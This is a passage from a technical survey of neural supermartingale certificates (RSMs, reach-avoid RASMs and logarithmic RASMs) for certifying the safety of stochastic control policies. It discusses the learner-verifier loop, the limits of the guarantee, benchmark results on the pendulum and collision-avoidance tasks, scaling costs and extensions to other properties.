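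The learner adds the counterexamples to the training set for the condition that failed. In the stability paper, the training set already contains all the grid points, so the learner instead draws N more simulated next states at each failing point to improve the estimate of the expected value there. Training then resumes from the current weights.

After a successful check, Žikelić and colleagues try to raise the certified probability slightly. They shift and rescale V so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum on the starting states is 1, then calculate a new p from V's lowest value on the unsafe states. Their appendix does not treat this step carefully enough. If V was above the old threshold throughout the unsafe set, the new threshold corresponds to a higher level of V, and the verifier has not checked the expected decrease between the two levels. It would have to check this to prove the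 higher probability.

### Limits of the guarantee

The procedure may never find a candidate that passes the check. Gradient descent can get stuck, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that a new round may produce a worse candidate than the one before. The procedure therefore returns "Unknown" after a time limit, which was three hours in the reach-avoid experiments.

That answer does not mean the policy is unsafe. The car's certificate 16x² is valid, but a verifier restricted to a mesh of 0.01 would always reject it, because the margin of 0.8 is greater than the decrease near the target. A safe policy may also lack a certificate that the chosen network can represent.

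A positive answer is guaranteed to hold for the real system only if f and d describe that system accurately. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the real car 0.2 metres to the right at every step, on top of the gusts in the model. From any position x more than 0.2 to the right of the centre, the car's next position is at least 0.5x + 0.2 − 0.1, which is again more than 0.2. A car that starts at 0.25 therefore never reaches the target, although 16x² certifies a probability of 92.3%. The certificate would still pass every check because the checks use the model's equation.

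## Results on test systems, computing cost and later extensions

The two AAAI papers tested the procedure on simulated systems with two state variables. Both used the pendulum and a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise. The second paper added an agent that must cross a square without hitting either of two obstacles.

### The first experiments

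Lechner and colleagues trained a policy for each system with PPO, froze it, and searched for an RSM with one hidden layer of 128 units. The state space was the region where |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the target was the region where this sum is at most 0.2. The pendulum took two rounds and 176 seconds with a mesh of 0.01. The linear system took four rounds and 559 seconds and needed a mesh of 0.002, which has 25 times as many grid points for the same area.

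For the reach-avoid experiments, Žikelić and colleagues trained each policy with 100 rounds of PPO, ran the loop with several values of p, and reported the highest value that the loop certified within three hours. They had no outside method to compare against, so they used an extension of their own earlier method as a baseline. This extension trains an RSM without considering the unsafe set, rescales it to be at most 1 on the starting states, and calculates p from the rescaled RSM's lowest value on the unsafe states.

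| System | Rescaled RSM | RASM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

A probability of 47.9% means that the pendulum's RSM was only 1.9 times as high on the unsafe states as its maximum on the initial states. A probability of 92.1% requires a ratio of 12.7. The low figures are not surprising, because RSM training does nothing to raise the function's values on the unsafe states. The comparison shows only that including the unsafe set in training helps.

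In a second experiment, the same group stopped PPO after only 20 rounds and tried to certify the resulting policies. With the policy frozen, the loop failed on all three systems. When the loop could also change the policy, it certified a probability of 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% for collision avoidance after three, but it still failed on the pendulum. Žikelić and colleagues describe this as repairing unsafe policies, but a failed search does not prove that the original policies were unsafe, and some of the improvement may have come from the new policies being easier to certify rather than safer. The repaired linear policy got a higher certified probability than the one trained for 100 rounds, so these figures probably depend a good deal on chance variation in training.

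### The cost of more dimensions

The distance between two states is the sum of their differences in each of the m state variables, so a cell whose states all lie within τ of its centre can extend only τ/m from it in each direction. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 therefore takes about (m/2τ)^m cells. With τ = 0.01, that is 10,000 cells for two variables, 3.4 million for three and 1.6 billion for four.

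At each grid point, the verifier also has to bound an expected value. The reach-avoid experiments did this by dividing each of the two noise components into 12 intervals, which gives 144 disturbance cells. With four state variables and the same noise, a single check would take about 230 billion evaluations of the certificate network. The number of disturbance cells grows exponentially with the number of noisy components.

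Lechner and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and suggest using a finer grid only where it is needed. This can save a lot of computation, but the growth is still exponential.

### The cost of a higher probability

As with the hand-worked car, a higher p forces a steeper RASM. If D is the shortest distance between the starting and unsafe states, the certificate's Lipschitz constant must satisfy

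L_V ≥ (1/(1−p) − 1)/D.

In the pendulum's reach-avoid task, D is 0.3, so L_V must be at least 30 for p = 0.9, 330 for p = 0.99 and 3.3 million for p = 0.999999. The margin τK is proportional to L_V, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a mesh about 11 times finer if the available decrease stays the same. The pendulum has two state variables, so the finer mesh has about 121 times as many points.

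This is a problem for safety-critical uses, where a 10% chance of failure is rarely acceptable. Better training cannot solve it, because the bound applies to every RASM.

### Logarithmic certificates

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, a retitled version of their paper cited in the previous section, train the logarithm of a RASM instead. Their logRASM is a continuous function V, which may be negative, with three conditions:

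- On the starting states, V ≤ 0.
- On the unsafe states, V ≥ ln(1/(1−p)).
- Outside the target, wherever V is below ln(1/(1−p)), ln E[exp V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for some fixed ε > 0.

If V meets these conditions, exp V is a RASM, so the reach-avoid theorem applies. The minimum Lipschitz constant of V is now ln(1/(1−p))/D. For the pendulum, this is 7.7 at p = 0.9 and 46 at p = 0.999999.

The function exp V is still as steep as any other RASM. The saving comes from the way the verifier extends its check from a grid point x̃ to a nearby state x. Let K = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1), and let V_low be a lower bound on V over the cell around x̃. Moving from x̃ to x changes V at the next state by at most τK, which multiplies exp V by at most exp(τK). If the verifier has shown that ln E[exp V(x̃′)] < V_low − τK, then

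E[exp V(x′)] ≤ exp(τK)·E[exp V(x̃′)] < exp(V_low) ≤ exp V(x).

In the logarithmic check, the margin is a fixed fraction of the certificate's value. The ordinary check subtracts the same amount everywhere, which must be large enough for the steepest part of the certificate, near the unsafe states. In one example with p = 0.9999, Badings and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic check permits a mesh more than 60 times coarser.

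The reduction in mesh points is even larger for the car example worked by hand. The function V(x) = 21.3·(|x| − 0.25) is at most 0 on the starting states and 13.8 at the edge of the unsafe states, which is enough for p = 0.999999. The smallest decrease outside the target is 1.46, at |x| = 0.2, where V is −1.07 and ln E[exp V(x′)] is −2.53. The decrease must exceed a margin of 2.5 × 21.3 × τ, which includes the fall in V within a cell, so any mesh τ below 0.027 works. This takes 28 evenly spaced points between the target and the unsafe states on both sides of the lane. An ordinary RASM would need a mesh below 0.00000026 and at least 2.7 million points.

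The logarithmic condition does have a disadvantage. By Jensen's inequality, ln E[exp V(x′)] is at least E[V(x′)], so for a given V the condition is harder to satisfy than an ordinary expected decrease. (The paper says "easier" at this point, which must be a slip, because the next sentence argues that the lower threshold outweighs the effect.)

### Tighter Lipschitz bounds

The original bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' largest column sums. Badings and colleagues use a small ReLU network to show that this bound can be far too high. The network's two hidden units receive 4x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, and its output adds the first unit to twice the second. The largest column sums of the two layers are 5 and 2, so the original bound is 10.

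That bound treats both hidden units as if they had the larger output weight, 2. The new method weights each unit by its effect on the output. Changing x₁ by 1 changes the first unit by at most 4 and the second by at most 1, so the output changes by at most 4·1 + 1·2 = 6.

The second improvement uses the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. Half of each unit's output is linear, so positive and negative effects can cancel in that half. If both units were entirely linear, the output would be 2x₁ + x₂, with a constant of 2. The new bound is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4. This bound is exact, because when only the first hidden unit is active, the output rises by 4 when x₁ rises by 1.

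The verifier needs new bounds in every round, so computing them quickly also matters. The method took 0.2 seconds on its first call and 0.0002 seconds on later ones. LipBaB, a program that gradually narrows the bound, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound than the method's.

Separate constants for changes in the state and the action also give a smaller value than the original formula, which uses a single constant L_f for both. For the pendulum, the separate constants are about 1.8 for the state and 8.4 for the action. With a policy constant L_π of 0.7, the original expression L_f·(L_π + 1) is 14.3, while the separate constants give 1.8 + 8.4 × 0.7, or about 7.7.

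Finally, the new verifier splits failing cells more finely the further they are from passing, up to a factor of 10 per round in two dimensions.

### How much these changes help

Badings and colleagues compared the new method with their own implementation of the original check, on the same hardware. They ran each task ten times with a limit of 30 minutes and counted it as solved if at least eight runs succeeded. The tasks included a harder version of the linear system, with obstacles between the starting states and the target. The times below are averages and exclude the initial training of the policy.

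| System | Highest p with the original check | New method at p = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 (699 seconds) | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder version | none | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 0.8 (721 seconds) | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 (252 seconds) | 137 seconds |

The original check failed here at p = 0.9 on the pendulum and collision avoidance, although the 2023 experiments certified slightly more than 90% on both. Those experiments had a three-hour limit and used different code, so the table does not measure the exact improvement over the published results. The baseline also benefited from the separate constants for state and action.

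Tests of each change on its own show that the logarithm matters most for high probabilities. With logRASMs but the old Lipschitz bounds, the method took between 216 and 239 seconds on the pendulum at every p from 0.8 to 0.999999. With the new bounds but ordinary RASMs, it took 108 seconds at p = 0.8 and 191 at p = 0.9, and failed at 0.95. On the harder linear system, it needed both changes to get beyond p = 0.99.

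Tighter Lipschitz bounds can't improve the pendulum results much further. At p = 0.999999, the new method's bound on L_V averaged 120, and LipBaB bounded the true constant between 67 and 81. The theoretical minimum is 46.

Systems with more state variables remain difficult. On a linear system with three, the new method reached p = 0.999999 in an average of 454 seconds, while the original check failed even at 0.9. On a robot moving in a plane, also with three variables, the new method reached 0.9999 but failed at 0.999999, and the other versions failed at every p tested. A drone model with four variables took up to 90 minutes, and only five of the ten runs succeeded at probabilities up to 0.9999. Its initial mesh was 0.06, which already requires about 1.2 million cells.

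The method's success also depends on its settings. When Badings and colleagues started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, the method failed on five of twelve pendulum tasks with one group of settings. With another group, it solved all twelve but failed on some of the other systems. Longer initial training tended to make certification slightly slower, perhaps because it fitted the policy too closely to the reward.

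### Other certificates and properties

Chatterjee and colleagues hypothesize that the learner-verifier loop works for any certificate whose conditions involve only exact and expected values of Lipschitz functions. This is plausible because interval arithmetic can bound both, and Lipschitz constants extend the result to states between grid points.

But the conditions must also leave some slack. A stochastic barrier function fits the description, yet the grid check always fails at its lowest point, as noted earlier. One remedy is to consider only a fixed number of steps T and let V rise by at most a small amount c per step on average. The probability that V reaches a level λ within T steps is then at most (V(x₀) + cT)/λ. In 2023, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti trained neural barrier functions this way for fixed time limits. They still used a learned certificate but changed the verifier to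 branch and bound, which splits regions until the bounds on each are good enough.

Even with slack, the check may take too much computation. The exponential of a logRASM is a Lipschitz function on a compact set, so it satisfies the hypothesis. But the general check would use the Lipschitz constant of exp V, which would remove most of the advantage of the logarithm. Badings and colleagues had to derive a separate check for this kind of certificate.

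Ansaripour and colleagues reused the loop for their stabilizing RSMs. Žikelić, Lechner, Verma and Chatterjee reused it in 2023 for longer tasks, which they divided into a graph of reach-avoid subtasks. The loop trains a policy and a RASM for each subtask, and the target of one subtask lies within the starting set of the next. The probabilities multiply along a path, so five subtasks certified at 95% each guarantee only 77% overall. To guarantee 95% overall, each subtask would need about 99%, which requires RASMs about five times steeper.

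To reduce this computation, the 2023 paper introduced multiplicative RASMs, whose expected value falls by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The car's certificate, V = 4|x|, has this property because it halves on average at each step outside the target. The car needs at least one step to reach an unsafe state, and by then the expected value of V has halved at least once. This halves the bound on the probability of failure, from 27.8% to 13.9%, without changing the certificate. A logRASM gives the same kind of proportional decrease, because subtracting ε from a logarithm multiplies the original value by exp(−ε).

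Other work extends the theory to omega-regular properties, which describe infinite behaviour, such as visiting a charging station infinitely often. An RSM can already prove this property with probability 1, since it shows that the system returns to the station from every state. More complicated properties need a finite automaton to track what has happened so far, with a separate certificate function for each of its states. In 2024, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy published certificates for omega-regular properties that hold with probability 1, and in 2025, Henzinger, Mallik, Sadeghi and Žikelić extended them to lower probabilities. A neural version could use both groups' theory, but their algorithms search for certificates of a fixed algebraic form, such as polynomials, instead of training networks.

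The loop would need to be adapted carefully to these certificates, because their value can jump at the border of a region. When the system crosses the border, the automaton may change state and a different certificate function may apply. A Lipschitz constant then no longer limits the change in value between neighbouring states. The verifier could still use interval arithmetic near the border and take the higher of the two functions' values.

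Continuous time requires a larger change. A certificate for discrete steps does not rule out that a car leaves its lane and returns between two steps. Badings and colleagues cite work from 2024 that uses neural supermartingale certificates for continuous-time systems. For a single state variable with drift b(x) and noise of strength σ(x), the expected rate of change of V is

b(x)·V′(x) + ½·σ(x)²·V″(x).

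This must be negative where the discrete condition would require an expected decrease. The formula contains derivatives of V, so it is outside the hypothesis, and an ordinary ReLU network is unsuitable because its slope changes abruptly. The verifier no longer has to average over disturbances, but it needs bounds on the network's derivatives.
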